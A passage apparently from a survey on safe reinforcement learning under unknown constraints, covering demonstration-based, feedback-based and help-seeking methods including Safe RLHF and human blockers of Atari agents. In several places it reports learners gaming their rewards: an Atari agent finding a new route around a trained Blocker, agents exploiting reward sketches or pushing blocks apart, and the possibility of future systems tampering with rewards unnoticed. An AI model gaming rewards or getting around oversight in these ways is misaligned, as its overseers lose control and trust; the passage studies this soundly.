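By the safety theorem, every policy in the hull meets the true constraints. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe, because the true safe set could be exactly the hull. Every demonstration would then be safe, and optimal for some rewards, but any policy outside the hull would violate the constraints. The hull is therefore the certified set for this problem, and extending it requires further information, such as another demonstration, a measured margin, or a person's judgement or help.

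The guarantee depends on the choice of features. In the earlier example, the dial vibrates dangerously between 6 and 8. Suppose safe operators used 5 and 9. If the only feature is the average setting, the hull runs from 5 to 9 and includes a policy that always chooses 7. The theorem doesn't apply because the danger isn't proportional to the setting. With a separate feature for how often a policy uses each setting, the hull contains only mixtures of 5 and 9, so it excludes 7.

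When the states and actions are finite, the designer can always use one feature for each state-action pair, which guarantees that the constraint is linear in the features. But the learner can then certify only policies that use the same state-action pairs as the demonstrators. Broader features let it generalise further, provided someone knows that they capture what makes behaviour unsafe.

An unsafe demonstration also invalidates the result. If one of the drivers above had features (4, 0) instead of (2, 0) and the rule allowed only 2 seconds in total, the hull would include (3, 0.5), which breaks the rule. Scobee and Sastry's method has the same weakness.

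As in other constrained Markov decision processes, the guarantee covers only expected costs. The designer usually has to estimate the feature expectations from a finite number of recordings. With enough recordings, CoCoRL's policies exceed the limits by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but halving ε requires four times as many recordings. A more cautious construction can avoid the excess, but it produces a smaller hull and needs more computation.

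The learner must also find a good policy in the hull without trying unsafe ones. CoCoRL rewrites the hull as a list of linear constraints and passes them to a standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. The theorem covers only policies in the hull, and this algorithm may try others during its search. Learning without any violations would need either a search that stays inside the hull, for example one that starts from a demonstrated policy, or a simulator to search in.

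How much reward the learner can earn depends on how varied the demonstrations are. If the experts act optimally for linear rewards that resemble the learner's future tasks, the probability of any regret falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The number of demonstrations required can be large because it grows with the number of corners of the true safe set. Ignoring constant factors, ten constraints on ten features can produce 100,000 corners.

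For a linear reward, the best policy in the hull is always at a corner and so is one of the demonstrations. Copying the best demonstrator would work just as well. CoCoRL becomes useful when the task or environment changes, because a copied policy may not suit the new task or may have different costs in the new environment.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids with limits on how often the learner could visit certain cells. It returned safe policies in all three settings, including one where movement was partly random during the demonstrations and became predictable afterwards. An idealised copy of the experts was safe before that change but unsafe after it. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning were unsafe throughout, even though one was given the experts' rewards.

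In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. In a second test, it learned among cautious drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both tests, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the hull was small and the search sometimes found no policy in it, so the car used its fallback action and stopped before the junction. Crashes also reduced the reward, and the policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided them, but these policies ignored speed limits and safe distances.

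### Costs that remain in practice

Recent experiments with human demonstrations give less encouraging results. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded a person controlling simulated robots by keyboard on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tests. Each method received 40 demonstrations per task, none of which incurred any safety cost.

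Their own algorithm, SafeQIL, neither infers an explicit constraint nor forbids everything unfamiliar. A network estimates the probability p that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones, and the learner's reward in that state is in effect

p · (task reward) + (1 − p) · ln(p).

In a familiar state, where p is close to 1, the learner receives the ordinary task reward. At p = 0.1, it receives a tenth of that reward and a penalty of about 2.1. If the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state exceeds the value at a similar demonstrated state, SafeQIL also lowers that estimate. This discourages the learner from leaving familiar states for a high reward, but still lets it learn how to return.

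The table shows the average safety cost per episode after training, with the reward in brackets. ICRL is the loop by Anwar and colleagues, and its row uses whichever of two tested settings had the lower cost.

| Method | Reach a goal | Circle within boundaries | Press buttons | Push an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |
| SafeQIL | 34.2 (5.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 57.2 (−0.6) |
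| VICRL | 63.0 (21.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 55.8 (−9.1) |
| ICRL | 42.8 (−0.5) | 34.1 (8.2) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 178.8 (1.2) |
| Imitation | 44.8 (7.2) | 34.0 (11.9) | 98.2 (0.1) | 88.0 (0.8) |
| Safety ignored | 49.2 (27.5) | 392.2 (58.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 245.4 (1.5) |

SafeQIL's cost was between 30% and 92% lower on every task than that of a learner that ignored safety. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that it consistently has lower costs than ICRL and VICRL. Their figures support this for ICRL but not for VICRL, which had the lower cost on three of the four tasks. On the last two tasks, SafeQIL earned more reward than VICRL, though both rewards were negative.

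Each average comes from only three training runs, and the runs varied widely. On the pushing task, VICRL's cost had a standard deviation of 71, so its lead of 1.4 over SafeQIL is too small to be meaningful. The gap between the methods and the human is much clearer. Only VICRL on the circling task came close to the human's combination of low cost and high reward.

The table also leaves out violations during training. SafeQIL starts with an untrained policy and acts in the simulator for a million steps while it learns. Like ICRL, it uses safe demonstrations to make the final policy safer, not to prevent violations during training.

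More demonstrations often didn't help. When Papadopoulos and Vouros gave SafeQIL two, four and eight times as many on the pushing task, its cost rose from 57 to 58, 100 and 77 respectively. They suspect that the person's strategy changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. Such variety can impair a network that has to separate familiar from unfamiliar states, whereas in CoCoRL's theory it is an advantage, because every additional safe policy either enlarges the hull or leaves it unchanged.

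They also describe a variant of ICRL that looks for a constraint that is, with a chosen level of confidence, at least as strict as the true one. This comes closer to what a safety guarantee needs than the smallest explanation does, but they did not include the variant in the comparison.

A policy trained only on acceptable behaviour can also leave the demonstrated range. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with two large pretrained robot-control models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, which they trained on demonstrations of four tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as lifting a pot. They set each joint's limits to its lowest and highest positions in the demonstrations, capped at what the hardware allows. They then tested the models under the same conditions as in training.

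On average, π0.5 kept all the joints within these limits in only 51.4% of steps, and Fast-WAM in 23.0%. With limits on speed as well, the figures fell to 48.1% and 20.0%. Small errors in imitating an action were enough to take the robot outside the range its teachers had used.

These breaches were not necessarily dangerous. The limits are based on what the demonstrators did, not on where damage begins, and a step counts as a breach if even one of the twelve joints is slightly outside its limit. Several limits are exactly zero, perhaps because a joint started or rested there, so even a tiny error could cross them. The models also completed 75% and 83% of their tasks. The experiment shows that training on safe data doesn't keep a policy within the range of those data, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would have caused harm.

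To solve the problem they measured, Ma and colleagues add a layer that enforces the limits. Both models produce a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in small steps. The layer shortens any step that would cross a limit. For example, if the dial had a limit of 5, the layer would halve a step from 4 to 6. With this layer, every movement stayed within the limits, and the models' success rates were 80% and 82%.

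Training also has to include the layer, so that the model learns to change direction near a limit. On a shoe-placing task, success fell from 98% to 3% when training ignored how the shortening depended on the model's output. But the layer only enforces limits that someone has already specified, and using the lowest and highest demonstrated values as limits is riskier than using the hull. For the three drivers at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), those values give a square that includes (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2), although no driver combined that much fast driving with that much time close behind another car.

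## Learning the constraint from human judgements

An operator's records contain the settings the operator used, but not the operator's opinion on whether setting 7 is safe. Someone who knows the machine can give that opinion before anyone turns the dial, and four correct answers of this kind were enough to place the limit between 5.625 and 6.25. A dial setting is easy to ask about because it is a single number, but a person usually has to see a robot's behaviour to judge it.

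### Imagined accidents

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, show people behaviour that never happened. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

1. Record runs in the real environment and train a neural network to predict what each action leads to. This network serves as a learned simulator.
2. Generate imagined runs in the simulator and ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
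3. Train a group of networks, the reward model, to predict these labels. Use it to generate more informative runs for the person to label, and repeat.
4. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, deploy an agent that plans its actions with the simulator and the reward model.

ReQueST looks for four kinds of imagined run. Some are runs on which the networks disagree most, and others differ as much as possible from earlier ones. Runs with the highest predicted reward expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good, while those with the lowest supply examples of danger. In each case the search maximises

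J(τ) + λ · log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how useful run τ would be and p(τ) is its probability under the learned simulator. With λ = 0, the result can be a sequence of events that no person could make sense of. With a very large λ, the person sees only ordinary behaviour.

In a simple navigation task, the reward model identified all the unsafe states and the agent never entered one, whereas agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. However, a program stood in for the person. The simulator also learned from random actions, which on a real machine could have caused the accidents the method is meant to avoid.

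Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced both with people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena through its own camera and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering through the arena, with instructions to explore it thoroughly and stay out of danger. This produced about 15,000 runs for training the simulator.

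The judgements took only 10 more person-hours. A contractor watched imagined clips of 50 frames and used the mouse to draw a curve for each, rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge. The first 500 of these *reward sketches* covered clips of random actions, and another 200 covered clips that the reward model rated especially high or low.

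Training this way led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while recording runs. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes and expect that more careful contractors would bring the number close to zero. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard learner ate all three. Because the sketches rewarded being near an apple, the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever, so the team added a hand-written bonus for making a nearby apple disappear.

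The sketches were much more useful than simple labels. When contractors marked moments only as good, neutral or unsafe, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, partly because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. Like a margin reading on the dial, a sketch shows how close the agent is to the goal or the danger even when it reaches neither.

This also explains how people can teach an agent about falls using a simulator trained without any. Rahtz and colleagues removed every run that contained a fall, retrained the simulator, collected new sketches and trained a new reward model. The agent was about as safe as before. Careful people often walk near the edge, so the simulator could still show approaches to it, and the contractors had given those moments negative rewards. The sketches marked a line inside the limit, like the warning lamp that lights at a margin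 of 1.

The method has less to learn from when nothing leads up to the danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing goes wrong until the gripper opens. Dropping plastic cups might teach the simulator what happens after that. The agent might also stay safe by sticking to behaviour that people rated highly, but that is not enough if the danger lies on the way to the goal.

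Their second arena had this problem. The distance between two blocks determined a standard learner's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and hardly ate any apples. Only ReQueST could do the task. Its agent touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge, though, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

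ReQueST also relies on people recognising danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues doubt that they always will, because a future system might tamper with its reward in ways that nobody notices. The method needs people to explore safely too, which 20 people can do in parallel in an arena but few can do with a helicopter in aerobatics.

### Labelling whole stretches of behaviour

In most other methods, an evaluator judges behaviour that the learner has actually carried out. One example is RLSF, which Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) present in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. After each round of training, an evaluator watches some of the learner's runs, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. This is less work than labelling every step, but the learner then has to work out which steps were unsafe.

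If p₁, …, p_k are the estimated probabilities that the steps in a segment are safe, the whole segment is safe with probability p₁ × … × p_k. Fitting this product directly works badly for long segments. With 1,000 steps and a probability of 0.99 for each, the product is 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. RLSF therefore uses a simpler *surrogate loss*. It gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best possible classifier then estimates

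p(step is safe) = (appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances),

and RLSF treats a step as unsafe if this is below one half.

Suppose setting 5 on the dial appears in ten segments, six of which also contain a setting above 6. The estimate for setting 5 is 0.4, so RLSF wrongly classifies it as unsafe. Setting 7 makes every segment it appears in unsafe, so its estimate is 0 and RLSF can't mistake it for safe. With correct labels, the surrogate loss can therefore cause false-unsafe errors but not false-safe ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy's estimated cost is never below its true cost, so any policy whose estimated cost is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit.

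The proof requires feedback on every state and action, including the dangerous ones, which on the dial would mean using every setting up to 10. This learner gets the same kind of label as the cautious learner that was stuck at 0, and its labels are informative only because it risks breaking the constraint. RLSF does limit the number of questions by showing the evaluator a run only if the run contains enough states that appear in no labelled run, so questions become rarer as the learner's behaviour settles.

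In seven of eleven simulated tasks, RLSF earned at least about 80% of the reward of the best run of a method that knew the true cost. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so these results don't show how well RLSF works when people make labelling mistakes. Longer segments were meant to reduce the labelling work, but on the harder tasks, where a robot touches small obstacles only briefly, the script also had to label individual steps.

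### Why comparisons underestimate rare disasters

People often find it easier to say which of two runs was more dangerous than to judge either on its own. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If C(τ) is the learned cost of run τ, the model assumes that a person considers run 1 safer than run 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂))).

If the two runs have equal costs, the probability is 0.5, and if run 2's cost is higher by 2, it is 0.88. Training adjusts the costs to make the recorded answers as likely as possible.

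Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that comparisons rank runs, whereas a constraint on expected cost depends on the size of each cost. Suppose the average cost must not exceed 5, and a policy produces nine runs that cost 2 each and one crash that costs 50. The true average is 6.8. A model that gives the crash a cost of 8 still ranks all ten runs correctly and puts the crash above 5, but its average is 2.6, so the learner would consider the policy safe. This kind of error is likely because one accident often leads to others, which makes a few runs cost far more than the rest. A robot that has hit an obstacle, for example, is more likely to be in trouble for the next few seconds too.

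Li and colleagues also collect a safe/unsafe label for each run. The standard loss for these labels pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above 0, which they use as the limit. Their own loss pushes it above a higher value δ, and they call the gap between 0 and δ the *dead zone*. They prove that, from the same starting point, their loss gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost than the standard loss does. The proof doesn't show how large δ should be. In their tests, δ = 0.1 was too small to help much, and δ = 2 made the learner overcautious. The algorithm therefore adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that people report.

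The table shows the average true cost after training on three simulated navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets.

| Method | Reach a goal (limit 20) | Push an object (limit 35) | Press buttons (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 20.7 (23.5) | 36.2 (4.8) | 38.3 (9.0) |
| Dead zone | 18.5 (23.4) | 34.9 (3.2) | 37.5 (8.7) |
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 27.0 (24.3) | 41.9 (4.1) | 50.8 (9.0) |
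| RLSF | 8.2 (5.8) | 20.1 (1.1) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

The standard model exceeded the limit on all three tasks, as the argument implies. The dead zone kept the average just below the limit, but on the pushing task the margin was only 0.1, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so some training runs probably ended above it. RLSF was far too cautious on these tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect its segment labels are the cause. Chirra and colleagues had avoided the problem on goal and pushing tasks by labelling single steps, and on the goal tasks they reported rewards close to those of a learner that knew the true cost.

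Li and colleagues assume that the human answers contain no mistakes. Their method also requires unsafe runs, first from recorded data and then from the policy being trained.

### Nudges in the right direction

A person watching a robot can also push it away from danger before an accident happens. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction of such a push, not its strength, which people often misjudge. The robot plans a short way ahead and stays inside an estimated constraint. The constraint is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and the robot keeps track of which weights could still be correct.

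Each correction rules out part of this set in two ways. Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, a push moves the robot towards a better balance of performance and safety, which they express with the same kind of log barrier that LB-SGD uses. They also assume that people push before the robot becomes unsafe, so the current plan must still be inside the true limit.

Suppose the limit on the dial is an unknown number θ, and the person wants to maximise x + ln(θ − x), where x is the dial's setting. This value is highest one unit below the limit. If the person nudges the dial down at 5.5, lower settings must be better, so θ is at most 6.5. The second assumption implies that θ is above 5.5, so a single nudge narrows the limit to a range of one unit.

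After each correction, the robot uses the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. Any cut through this point removes at least 1/r of the set's volume, where r is the number of unknown weights. With two weights, 20 corrections leave less than a millionth of the original volume, but with ten weights the same reduction could take 132. Xie and colleagues use this bound to calculate in advance the most corrections that could be needed. If the true weights were never in the set, the estimate moves towards the edge of the original range, which indicates to the designer that the features or the range are wrong.

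Choosing the centre speeds up learning but isn't safe. If the limit on the dial could be anywhere from 5 to 10, the robot assumes 7.5 and heads for 6.5, which is beyond the true limit of 6. A learner that used only certified settings would assume 5. Xie and colleagues rely on the person to correct the robot in time or press an emergency stop.

Fifteen volunteers tested the method. In two computer games, they taught a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of trials in each game, after about 16 corrections, though the drone and the arm hit the obstacles during learning. They then taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink while moving, and succeeded in 84% of trials after about seven corrections. The team sealed the nozzle of the watering pot during learning so that a badly tilted pot could not spill. Designers of other systems may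 be able to remove the hazard in a similar way while the learner practises.

Most failures in the games followed wrong corrections. A single correction in the wrong direction can permanently remove the true weights from the set of candidates. The learned constraint also covered only what the task required. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so people corrected the drone near the top edge, and it learned almost nothing about the bottom edge.

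### Warnings with a known miss rate

The least demanding request is to watch a run and stop it when it looks unsafe. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, turn a small number of such stops into an alarm with a guaranteed miss rate. They record the state in which the person stopped each unsafe run and need some measure of how different two states are. Suppose there are N stopped runs and the alarm may miss at most a share ε of future failures:

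1. For each of the N recorded states, find the distance to the nearest other one.
2. Sort these distances and pick number k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it r.
3. During operation, sound the alarm whenever the robot's state is within r of a recorded state.

With 25 stopped runs and ε = 0.2, k is 21, so r is the 21st smallest distance. The method uses a statistical technique called *conformal prediction*. If future failures come from the same source as the recorded ones, the next failure is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is unlikely to be unusually far from the others. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the distance measure is, but a bad measure causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduce these by also using the distance to the nearest safe state.

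With N recorded failures, the permitted miss rate can't be lower than 1/(N + 1). Twenty-five failures allow a rate of about 4%, a rate of 1% requires 99 failures, and 0.1% requires 999. Because lower rates require more unsafe events, Feldman and colleagues collect them in simulation or from past operation. The guarantee is an average over possible data sets, so an unlucky set of 25 failures can give a higher miss rate.

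An alarm is only useful if the robot can respond to it. In a simulated room with four pillars that the planner didn't know about, a quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. The team tested several ways of using the alarm region, with ε = 0.1. One version steered towards an earlier safe flight when the planned path entered the region, which cut the crash rate to 14%. Another treated the region as a set of forbidden states and still crashed in 32% of flights, mostly at the corners of the pillars. Avoiding the region had changed where the quadcopter flew, so the new crashes no longer came from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the guarantee didn't apply. A similar problem arises if the robot meets a kind of failure missing from the data.

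The guarantee therefore does not apply to a learner that adds the alarm region to its constraint and then keeps optimising. The first version avoids this problem until the alarm sounds, because the robot follows its original policy until then.

The table compares these forms of feedback by what a single answer reveals and whether somebody or something has to behave unsafely first.

| Feedback | What one answer reveals | Unsafe behaviour during learning |
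|---|---|---|
| Sketch of an imagined run (Rahtz and colleagues) | How close each moment is to the goal or danger | Only imagined, apart from accidents while recording |
| Label on a segment (Chirra and colleagues) | Whether any step in it was unsafe | Learner performs it |
| Comparison of two runs (Li and colleagues) | Which run was more dangerous | Learner performs it, and recorded runs contain it |
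| Directional correction (Xie and colleagues) | Which constraints are still possible | Not required, but happens if a correction comes too late |
| Stopping a run (Feldman and colleagues) | One state in which behaviour became unsafe | Robot performs it at least 1/ε − 1 times, possibly in simulation |

The same kind of question can sometimes be asked about either real or simulated behaviour. Reddy and colleagues note that people could also compare pairs of imagined runs, so that the unsafe behaviour would happen in the learned simulator instead of on the real machine.

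### Helpful and harmless language models

A language model's actions are its responses, and no sensor can measure their harm, so human judgement is often the only available signal. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Each choice has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for a burglary might be very helpful to the person who asked but harmful to others.

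Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates helpfulness from harmlessness. People compare responses for helpfulness to train a reward model, and separately for harmlessness to train a cost model. They also label each response as safe or unsafe, which gives the cost model a zero point. Li and colleagues explain that such a label amounts to a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the limit. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within the limit. Like many algorithms for CMDPs, it uses an adjustable weight on the cost.

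Like other limits on an average, this one can be met even if some responses are unsafe. With a limit of 0, 99 responses with a cost of −1 can offset one very harmful response with a cost of 50. The average is also only the cost model's estimate. It may be too low for the reason Li and colleagues give, and training may find responses that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless. In their test on a small language model, Safe RLHF and the dead-zone method had almost the same average cost, −2.97 and −3.03, but an AI judge gave them harmlessness win rates of 76.5% and 82.1%.

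The adjustable weight also makes policies oscillate around the limit, so violations occur during training too. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures this for a related method with the same kind of weight. On a language model with 3 billion parameters, 43.5% of the policies the method passed through were over the limit, according to their estimated margins.

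### Keeping every trial policy within the limit

The algorithm that the same paper proposes, ZO-LBPG, keeps every policy within the limit during training, including the slightly altered policies that it tries out in order to learn. It maximises

V_r + η · (ln m₁ + … + ln m_k),

where V_r is the policy's expected helpfulness, m₁ to m_k are its safety margins for k kinds of harm, and η is a small positive number. Each margin is the policy's expected harmlessness minus a required minimum. As with LB-SGD, the logarithm falls to minus infinity at the limit. But LB-SGD reads its margins from a sensor, and ZO-LBPG has to estimate them from yes/no answers.

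ZO-LBPG estimates a response's margin by asking many people whether the response is acceptable. The theory assumes that a known curve relates the margin to the share of people who say yes. With the logistic curve, a share of 50% implies a margin of 0, and a share of 73% implies a margin of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. ZO-LBPG averages these margins over many responses and subtracts an allowance for error. This cautious estimate also strengthens the barrier's push away from the limit.

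ZO-LBPG alters the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions to find out which way to change the policy. For each direction, it generates one response from the altered policy and one from the original, using the same random numbers so that any difference between the responses comes from the alteration. People then judge which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. Averaging their answers over the directions gives estimates of the slopes of helpfulness and of each margin. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates these slopes by comparing outcomes, without a formula for the slopes.

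The algorithm limits each step in the same way as LB-SGD, to at most

α / (2β + √(Mα))

for every margin. Here α is the cautious estimate of the margin, β is a cautiously high estimate of its rate of change, and M again bounds how fast that rate can change. For example, suppose the estimated margin is 1.0 with an error allowance of 0.2, the estimated rate is 0.5 with an allowance of 0.1, and M is 1. Then α is 0.8, β is 0.6 and the step can be at most 0.38. In the worst case, this step reduces the margin by 0.6 × 0.38 + 0.38²/2 ≈ 0.30, which is less than half of 0.8. A second limit on the step ensures that the barrier objective improves.

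Repeated halving would eventually leave almost no margin, so the proof must also show that the barrier pushes the policy away from the limits before this happens. This requires assuming that, near any limit, some change to the policy increases every margin that is close to zero. Under this assumption, no margin ever falls below cη, where c is a constant. The random alterations are small enough to reduce any margin by at most cη/2, so the altered policies are also safe.

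This guaranteed minimum, c, can be extremely small when there are several kinds of harm. Under the most favourable conditions the theorem allows, c is about 0.08 for one constraint and 0.00001 for three. The estimates must be accurate enough to work at such margins.

The theorem requires several other things:

- The designer must supply a first policy that meets every constraint with some margin.
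- The designer must know the curve that links margins to human answers, and bounds on how fast the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters.
- Enough people must judge enough responses in every iteration to keep the errors within their allowances.

Each iteration's estimates are then accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, and adding up the failure probabilities over T iterations gives the theorem's overall probability of 1 − Tδ.

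The curve may be the hardest of these to establish. Using it means treating disagreement between people as a measure of how close a response is to the limit. If most people overlook a certain kind of harm, a large majority will call the response acceptable, and the algorithm will infer that it is well within the limit. Asking more people doesn't help, because most of them will overlook the harm too.

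The main practical obstacle is the number of human answers required. Halving the permitted loss of performance multiplies the leading term in that number by 256, and another term grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters. In the language-model experiment, ZO-LBPG adjusted only eight parameters. In each of 300 iterations, each of 256 evaluators judged 1,024 single responses and compared 512 pairs on both helpfulness and harmlessness, for a total of about 157 million answers. The evaluators were simulated using existing reward and cost models.

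None of ZO-LBPG's policies exceeded the limit in the three training runs, including the altered ones. The smallest estimated margin among the unaltered policies was 0.025. ZO-LBPG's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, while the related method reached 2.94 by repeatedly exceeding the limit. When training ignored harmlessness, the margin fell to about −0.9.

This guarantee about training is much stronger than Safe RLHF's, but it still applies only to averages, so a policy that counts as safe can give some harmful responses in every iteration.

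## Asking for help and abstaining

If the learner can't certify that setting 5 on the dial is safe, it can gather more evidence, let a mentor who knows the machine choose the setting for this round, or abstain by going back to 0. A mentor decides what happens next, whereas most of the evaluators in the previous section judged imagined or past behaviour. The learner no longer has to certify every action, but it does have to recognise when it needs help.

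### Blocking dangerous actions

The simplest arrangement is to have a person watch all the time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games. A human checked each action before it reached the game. If the action was catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe one and penalized the learner. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the human's decisions, took over permanently.

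The team chose certain events to count as catastrophes, since losing at Atari causes no real harm. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw it, the learner caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well.

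A learner that was penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after a learner had mastered Pong, its probability of attempting a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3, so the Blocker could never be switched off.

The method failed in Road Runner, where a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, which is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight but still about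 100 deaths per million frames.

The human's working time is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

Collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes in Pong took about 4.4 hours of human watching (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). It was this quick only because an untrained learner attempts catastrophes so often. Once the learner had become careful, it made about one attempt per 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, a learner might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and watching that many frames would take at least a year.

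*UniIntervene++* (2026), a recent method for training robots, also uses a learned program to time interventions, with a human ready to take over. Saunders and colleagues suggested saving labour another way, by calling the human only when the learner nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. This requires a detector that never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

### Why average safety is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how rarely a learner can ask and still stay safe. In each round the learner sees an input x, which describes the situation, and either picks an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in this round, if none has happened before. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The probability of getting through all T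 rounds is therefore the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Most learning theory adds payoffs across rounds rather than multiplying them. A learner with a 0.1% risk in every round has a payoff of 0.999 per round, which adds up to 999 out of a possible 1,000 after 1,000 rounds. But the product is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, so the learner has only a 37% chance of getting that far. After 10,000 rounds the chance is about 0.005%. A typical guarantee for sums lets the total loss over T rounds grow like √T, which over a million rounds allows an average loss of 0.001 per round, the same as this learner's.

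Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's product minus the learner's product. They require both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to go to zero as T grows. If every violation is a catastrophe, the learner's product is the probability that a run has no violations. Zero-violation learning keeps this probability above 1 − δ.

The learner never observes a payoff, and everything it knows comes from the mentor's choices. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody learns that it went well this time, but not whether the risk was 2% or 20%. People can sometimes recognise a close call, which still doesn't tell them the exact probability, but this learner never observes how close it came to a violation.

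### Borrowing an answer from a similar situation

To ask less often over time, the learner has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Both payoffs on the left are for the present situation x, the first for what the mentor would do now and the second for what the mentor did in x′. Suppose the limit on the dial depends on the temperature of the room, and L is 0.01 per degree. If a learner at 20.5 °C copies what the operator did at 20 °C, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.005 lower than the operator's would be.

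Even so, there are problems on which no learner can succeed if it asks for help in only a vanishing share of rounds. Let the inputs be random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is harmless at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where its risk is 1 in 20,000 if L = 1. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next.

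Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 times knows the right action in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and about half of its guesses are wrong. These roughly 450,000 wrong actions carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so the learner's chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove the general result by letting the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The worst-case regret then goes to 1, its maximum.

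The example works only if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result instead assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. A finite *VC dimension* is enough for this if the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in a few places. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the rule "choose action 1 above some threshold", and it is the number of sections in the example with sections. The other condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an adversary to choose the inputs.

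The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Give a weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the class.
2. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weights of the policies that disagree.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
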